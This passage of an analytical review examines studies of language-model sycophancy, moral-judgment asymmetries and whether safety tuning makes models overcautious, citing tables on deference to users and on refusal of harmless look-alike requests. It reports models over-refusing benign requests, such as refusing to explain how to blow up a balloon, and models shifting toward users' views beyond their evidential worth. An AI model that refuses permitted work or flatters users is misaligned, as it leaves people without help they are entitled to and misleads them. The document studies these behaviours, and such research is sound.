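Chance alone would make about 5% of cases look asymmetric before correction, too few to explain the first two results. Sycophancy alone doesn't explain them either, because the cues were equally direct in both directions. The models must also have responded to what they were asked to favor. In some BBQ questions, for example, the models tended to link negative traits with poorer people, but cues moved them away from that stereotype more easily than toward it.

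The same could be true of excuses. If a model yields more to a user who pleads for mercy than to one who demands blame, the difference comes from what the user requests, and deference to users can't explain it. The audit doesn't show that models do this, because its options were groups of people and competing values rather than mild and harsh verdicts on one act. It also combines the user's preference with six other cues. A version for moral judgment could have the same uninvolved user say that the woman deserves more blame in one conversation and less in another.

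### Views far from the model's own

The initial distance between the model's view and the user's also matters. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale between two options. They then reminded each model of its answer and presented an argument for a position on the other side of the scale.

They measured how much probability the model's original answer lost and how much the advocated answer gained. These are the averages for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in percentage points:

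| Distance between the two answers | Lost by the original answer | Gained by the advocated answer | Gain as a share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.1 | 19.4 | 67% |
| 2 | 54.2 | 38.9 | 72% |
| 3 | 38.9 | 10.6 | 27% |
| 4 | 34.5 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 5 | 25.6 | 0.0 | 0% |

Distant arguments still lowered the model's confidence in its own answer, but almost never made it switch to the other one. Across all distances combined, every model's confidence in its original answer fell by more than its confidence in the advocated answer rose. In most models this gap was much larger at long distances, though DeepSeek-V3.2 accommodated distant views more than near ones.

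This asymmetry is different from the one between mercy and blame, and is partly due to how it was measured. If a model moves from 2 to 3 when given an argument for 6, the argument has affected its answer, but the probability of answering exactly 6 hasn't changed. Wang and Koch also calculated how far the average answer moved. Claude closed 46% of the gap when the advocated answer was one or two points away, and 12% when it was at least four points away. At those rates, an argument for an answer two points away would move it by about 0.9 points, and one for an answer four points away by about 0.5. Arguments for distant answers did have less effect, but the change in the probability of the exact answer exaggerates the difference.

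If judgments of blame work the same way, a model could seem lenient or harsh because of how far a user's rating is from its own. Suppose a model rates an act 6 on a seven-point scale of blame. A user who argues for 2 is four points away and an accuser who argues for 7 is one point away, so the model may resist the first more without favoring accusers. If its initial rating were 2, it would seem to favor excuses instead. To separate distance from direction, researchers could use acts the model initially rates 4 and have users argue for 2 and 6.

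In another experiment, Wang and Koch attributed a planted answer to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. They recorded how often the model then gave that answer a higher probability than its original one:

| Model | Its own earlier answer | The user's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2% | 60.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
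| GPT-5.4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7% | 12.8% | 13.9% |

Wang and Koch treat the first two columns as the critical test of sycophancy, and no model adopted the user's answer more often than the answer attributed to the model itself. But a model may follow its own earlier answer for consistency, so the last two columns make a better comparison. GPT-4o was far more likely to adopt the user's answer than another AI's. For the newer models shown here, the difference was about 5 points or less, and Qwen-3.7-Max adopted the other AI's answer slightly more often.

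### When is it reasonable to believe the user?

Even the comparison with another AI doesn't prove sycophancy, because a person's opinion may be better evidence than a machine's. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as moving further toward the user's belief than the belief's value as evidence justifies. Some movement is reasonable, but it is hard to work out how much.

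Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, proposed two tests. In the first, a model estimates a probability under three conditions: nobody gives an opinion, a named third party believes the outcome is likely, or the user believes it is likely. They use the shift caused by the third party's opinion to estimate how much an opinion is worth as evidence. If the model shifts further when the user holds the same opinion, they count the extra shift as sycophancy.

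The tasks were to predict how a conversation would end, judge the morality of an act, and judge whether behavior was acceptable in a given culture. The table shows the average change in log-odds toward the stated opinion:

| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion | Extra effect when it is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
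| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

The extra effect was statistically clear in every model, but its size varied widely. It would raise a probability of 0.50 to about 0.52 in GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and to 0.76 in the smallest Llama. Comparing only the user's opinion with no opinion would have overstated sycophancy in GPT-4o mini, because most of that model's shift also occurred when the opinion came from a third party.

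The second test checks whether a model's probabilities fit together. Suppose a model gives an act a 0.50 probability of being wrong. It also says that a certain detail would be present in 60% of cases where such an act is wrong and 30% of cases where it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, learning the detail should raise the probability of "wrong" to

(0.60 × 0.50) / (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50) = 0.67

If the model's estimate is instead 0.75 and rises to 0.85 after the user calls the act wrong, its error increases from 0.08 to 0.18. If the estimate had started too low, at 0.55, the same 10-point rise would have reduced the error from 0.12 to 0.02. Atwell and colleagues generally found that the user's opinion increased error when models' estimates were already too high and reduced it when they were too low. They describe the improvement as being right for the wrong reason.

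The benchmark of 0.67 doesn't account for the user's opinion, though. If that opinion is informative, a model may be justified in moving past 0.67. So although the second test shows how deference interacts with a model's other errors, the comparison with a third party is the better test of whether the deference is excessive.

In a personal quarrel, even treating the two opinions equally could be too generous to the user, because a person who says "I did nothing wrong" has a stake in the answer, unlike the users in these experiments.

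The moral task is close to the experiment needed to settle the question, because its evidence consists of added details that make an act more or less acceptable. But the main results combine all three tasks and don't separate mitigating details from aggravating ones. Results from factual tasks also may not apply to moral ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* suggests that excessive agreement about facts and excessive validation of a user's moral views may be different behaviors with the same name.

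### When a self-defense backfires

Simple deference doesn't easily explain why models blamed AITA narrators more after the narrators said they had done nothing wrong. If models adopted the narrator's opinion, that statement should have reduced blame. Distance between the narrator's claim and the original verdict is also an unlikely explanation, since most of the original verdicts had already cleared the narrator.

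The models may not have treated the narrator as their user. The main experiment asked them to classify a forum post, so any sycophancy would have been directed at whoever wanted the classification. A model could judge a narrator severely in that setting and still agree with a user who defends themselves in conversation. The defending style in *BayesBench* is closer to such a conversation, but its average error doesn't show which way the verdicts moved.

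Models also sometimes react against pressure. In the audit by Blandfort and colleagues, 17.7% of the significant effects on choices about whom to save went against the cue, and 10.5% of those on BBQ did. These reversals were most common after weak evidence and survey results, so they may have little to do with a narrator's claim of innocence. GPT-5.2 without reasoning accounted for many of them, while DeepSeek almost never reversed.

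A model can also favor users in general and still penalize defensiveness. It might be 10 points less likely to blame the woman when she asks about the parked car herself, then become 2 points more likely to blame her if she insists that she did nothing wrong. It would still be 8 points less likely to blame her than to blame a stranger. The AITA experiment measured only the second kind of effect, so it counts against the idea that models adopt whatever users say about themselves, but not against a broader bias in users' favor.

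## Does training make models lenient or cautious?

Training could also make a model weigh details unequally, no matter who asks. Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then tune it to follow instructions, give answers that people rate highly, and refuse dangerous requests. This tuning could make the model's verdicts more lenient or more cautious.

The leniency hypothesis is that training on human approval rewards charitable readings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters compare a model's replies, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. If raters prefer replies that find a decent reason for what someone did, the model may learn to give mitigating details extra weight.

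The caution hypothesis is that safety training makes models give more weight to warning signs than to reassurances. A model that learns to refuse requests about bombs and poisons may become more cautious about anything that resembles them. simeon_c (2026), in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, argues that guardrails against misuse make models "paranoid" about anything remotely connected to a forbidden topic. A model has to resist persistent and sophisticated attempts to persuade it, and resistance that strong may also affect how it responds to innocent requests. This argument is an opinion prompted by one incident rather than a measured result.

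### What the two hypotheses predict

Researchers could test both hypotheses by giving a base model and its tuned version the same bare case, then adding equally strong mitigating and aggravating details. Let M be how far the mitigating detail lowers the log-odds of "wrong", and A how far the aggravating detail raises them. The effect of tuning on the balance is

(M − A in the tuned model) − (M − A in the base model)

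The leniency hypothesis predicts a positive result, and the caution hypothesis predicts a negative one. If the result is zero, tuning did not change the balance, so any asymmetry was already in the base model.

Flip rates could give the wrong answer here, because tuning may also change the probability of a "wrong" verdict before any details are added. Suppose it lowers that probability from 0.80 to 0.60. An excuse with the same weight in both models, dividing the odds of "wrong" by 2.25, would then flip only the tuned model's verdict.

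Both hypotheses could also be true. Training for approval might mainly affect how models judge people's conduct, while safety training affects which requests they answer. If both affected the same verdicts, their effects could cancel out. Comparing a base model with versions that had only one kind of training would separate the two effects.

No published study appears to have compared base and tuned models on matched mitigating and aggravating details. Comparing models from different companies is a poor substitute. In Contextual MoralChoice, for example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the least willing to break a rule, but they differ from other companies' models in much more than their safety training.

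### What developers ask for

Developers intend some asymmetry. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, includes a rule to assume best intentions. If a request has both acceptable and unacceptable readings, the model should choose an acceptable one and not judge the user. For instance, it should treat "legal insider trading" as a question about the lawful kind.

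A model that presumes innocent purposes should change its judgment much more when it learns that this presumption was wrong than when it learns that it was right. The same is true of a reader who presumes that a collision was an accident. The model can therefore look suspicious in a test of symmetry, even though the asymmetry comes from its initial trust.

With dangerous information, the default is instead to refuse. OpenAI forbids models to give a precise recipe for methamphetamine in any context, including historical or educational ones. A bad reason can't change the decision because the model should already refuse a request that gives no reason, and the rule prevents a good reason from changing it either.

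Between these extremes, the right response depends on the purpose of the request. A model should refuse to explain how to get away with shoplifting, but it should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. OpenAI accepts that a thief could use the advice meant for shopkeepers, and considers that human misuse rather than bad behavior by the model.

Models should be less trusting when a false claim would let someone get around a rule. In one example, a 41-year-old father asks a model to change his mind about a political candidate. The model should give him general arguments instead of persuasion tailored to him, because otherwise people could evade the ban on targeted manipulation by pretending to be their target.

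Some rules limit how far a good reason can change a model's response. If a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should advise them on appealing the insurer's decision instead, because a legitimate goal doesn't justify forbidden help. Models should also disregard moral arguments for reinterpreting a higher-ranking rule, such as a claim that thousands will otherwise die. When two of the highest-ranking rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

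OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argued that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them "philosophically and practically similar", so the 2025 rules are probably still a fair guide, though individual passages may have changed.

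Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. Yet the version published in January 2026 states explicitly that Claude should scrutinize requests to unlock a behavior more closely than requests to be more careful. A user's stated purpose can count for or against helping. Good evidence that a user is a doctor can justify more detail about medication doses, although people may pose as doctors. Clear ill intent can be a reason to refuse help that Claude would otherwise give.

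The consequences of mistakes can justify these different levels of scrutiny. Someone who asks for more caution than they need gets a less useful answer, while someone who falsely claims to be a doctor may hurt somebody. This difference in harm doesn't justify discounting an excuse when a bystander asks who was at fault in a quarrel. The rules also describe how models are meant to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

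### Refusals in the training data

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested one way that safety training could make models too cautious. In safety datasets, the response to a harmful request is usually a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by a reason. They suspected that models learn to associate the stock refusal with alarming words instead of harmful aims, and then refuse harmless requests containing similar words.

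Researchers tuned four small base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They kept the requests the same but varied whether the answers to the harmful ones contained a refusal and a reason, only the refusal, or only the reason. A Llama model trained on refusals with reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. When trained on reasons alone, it explained how to inflate the balloon, but still warned against blowing up a house and gave no instructions for doing so.

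The table shows how often two of the models complied with requests. Each cell gives the results for two separate test sets:

| Model | Safety answers in training | Harmful requests | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal and reason | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reason only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal and reason | 1%, 0% | 49%, 55% |
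| Mistral 7B | Refusal only | 5%, 1% | 56%, 53% |
| Mistral 7B | Reason only | 4%, 6% | 75%, 77% |

Moving the refusal from the beginning of the answer to the end also raised Llama's compliance with harmless requests, to 60% and 54%. Using a reason that named the request, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", instead of the general "this kind of behavior is illegal" raised compliance with harmless requests from 66% and 60% to 80% and 72%.

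These results partly support the caution hypothesis. In the balloon question, the warning sign "blow up" outweighed the reassuring word "balloon" after the usual form of training. But much of this caution seems to come from the stock refusal, since models trained only on reasons still refused nearly all harmful requests.

Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals make models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But Mistral may have just become more willing to answer everything when the refusals were removed from its training, a simpler explanation that fits its figures at least as well. The log-odds of refusing harmless requests fell by 1.14 and 1.01. On the first set of harmful requests, refusals fell from 99% to 96%, a drop of 1.42 in log-odds. Because those percentages are rounded, the actual drop could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.2, a range that includes both drops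 for harmless requests.

The results for Llama are mixed. Its log-odds of refusal fell by 1.34 and 0.77 for harmless requests, and by roughly zero and 1.14 for harmful ones. A stock refusal may therefore lower the threshold for refusing without changing how the model weighs warnings and reassurances. Removing it was still worthwhile in practice, because the models answered many more harmless requests and only a few more harmful ones.

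The main results compare different kinds of safety training but include no version without any, so they don't show how much caution safety training adds overall. As with the boundary pairs, the harmless requests also differ from the harmful ones in what they ask for. Researchers could avoid this problem by running the locked-car test described earlier on models trained in each of these ways.

### The same components before and after tuning

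Another way to study tuning is to check whether it changes the parts of a model that produce moral verdicts. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, examined base and tuned versions of seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and measured whether a word like "justified" or a word like "wrong" was more likely to come next. This works for base models because they are built to continue text.

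The test used 227 pairs of short phrases. The phrases in each pair differ by a few words that make one better than the other, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs involve morality, etiquette, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. Others describe better and worse things or situations without judging anyone's conduct.

Liga and colleagues then looked for attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier words) that affected the moral answers. They copied a head's output from one phrase in a pair to the other and measured how much the answer changed. They selected ten heads in each model this way and tested them on new pairs.

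In all 14 models, these heads were part of a general pathway for evaluation. When the sentence ended in "morally", they accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about etiquette and the other standards (a ratio of 1.00, margin of error 0.92 to 1.07). Removing their output reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, it reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable behavior by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten heads chosen at random.

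The pathway worked in much the same way before and after tuning, so tuning doesn't seem to create a separate system for moral judgment. This is consistent with both hypotheses, because tuning could make the same components respond more strongly to bad motives or to good ones.

The published comparison can't detect such a change, because it measures only the preference for the better phrase over the worse one. Like Jhang's average, it has no midpoint, so a tuned model that responds mostly to the worse phrase could show the same preference as a base model that responds equally to both. Adding a neutral phrase, such as talking to a crying child, would reveal the difference. Some pairs would be especially useful because their phrases differ only in the purpose or reason for the act.

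The researchers also gave the tuned models plain text without the chat format these models normally use. Developers tune models largely on conversations, so some effects of tuning may appear only in the chat format. A complete test would compare the base and tuned models in both formats.

Liga and colleagues also found that, when the word "morally" was absent, the heads accounted for as much of the effect when something good or bad happened to a person as when someone broke a norm. If a model were generally more sensitive to bad news than to good, these heads could carry that bias into its moral judgments.

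### When a patient gets worse

The best evidence of greater sensitivity to bad news comes from medicine. Zeng and Zhang used the records of intensive-care patients and asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the probability that a patient would need invasive mechanical ventilation within 24 hours. In 4,545 cases, they held the model's earlier estimate fixed and added breathing measurements that showed the patient getting worse or better. The added evidence came in three strengths:

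| Strength of evidence | Change after worsening | Change after improvement | Raw difference | Difference in shares of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 | −11.7 | 4.8 | −3.0 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 | 12.1 | +6.1 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 | 19.7 | +15.8 |

All figures are in percentage points, and a positive difference means a larger response to worsening. After the correction for headroom, the model responded slightly more to improvement when the evidence was subtle, but it still responded more to worsening when the evidence was moderate or strong.

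Headroom correction is also biased, because it exaggerates the response to improvement for estimates below 50%, as the example of the even-handed judge showed. The published averages are roughly what we'd see if every estimate had started near 40%. From there, worsening evidence would raise the log-odds by 0.66, 1.29 and 2.16, while improving evidence would lower them by 0.52, 0.90 and 1.37. On this rough calculation, the model responded more strongly to worsening evidence at all three strengths.

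Extra text doesn't explain the difference, because neutral evidence didn't change the estimates at all and repeating known information moved them by an average of only 0.74 points. These results also rule out a constant tendency to raise the estimate whenever the model gives a new one.

A floor on the model's estimates could explain more. If the model rarely reports a risk below 5%, good news can barely lower an estimate that is already 5%, but the headroom correction still counts those five points as available room. Zeng and Zhang divided the cases into four groups by the earlier estimate. With strong evidence, the headroom-corrected difference was 32.4 points in the lowest-risk group and between 3.6 and 6.7 points in the others. Since the overall average was 15.8, the lowest-risk group must have contributed roughly three-quarters of the total or more.

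Other figures fit this explanation. When the evidence improved, the estimate failed to fall in 8% to 13% of cases, while it failed to rise in less than 3% of cases when the evidence worsened. Zeng and Zhang argue against a simple floor or ceiling effect because the difference was positive in all four groups. But an even-handed judge who starts above 50% also shows a positive difference after headroom correction, so the small differences in the higher-risk groups are weak evidence of bias. Reporting log-odds for each group and excluding estimates near the model's usual minimum would give a clearer answer.

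The good and bad readings may also have differed in strength as evidence. Very low oxygen can itself be a reason to put a patient on a ventilator, while a good reading doesn't rule out a collapse later that day. Oxygen saturation can't rise above 100%, so nearly normal readings have much more room to fall than to rise. Equal changes in the measurements could therefore justify unequal changes in the estimate.

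Even if the asymmetry is real, this experiment can't show that safety training caused it. Zeng and Zhang tested eight models in another part of the study, but only Qwen3-8B in this one, and they didn't test its base version. The model also did barely better than guessing at the task. When it compared a patient who would need ventilation with one who wouldn't, it rated the first as higher risk about 54.5% of the time.

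The same model also doesn't seem to give bad news extra weight in every setting. It responded about equally to positive and negative emotions in Saim and Jiang's everyday conflicts, and another Qwen model responded more to a good record than to a bad one in La Cava and Tagarelli's experiment. The stronger response to worsening may therefore be specific to medical risk, or to these measurements.

Researchers could avoid the problem of unequal evidence by inventing a medical test. They could tell a model how often sick and healthy people test positive, choosing the rates so that a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by five and a negative result divides them by five. Giving the same problem to a base model and its tuned version would show whether tuning had made the model give more weight to bad news. Asking instead whether someone had lied would show whether any bias extended to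 judgments of conduct.
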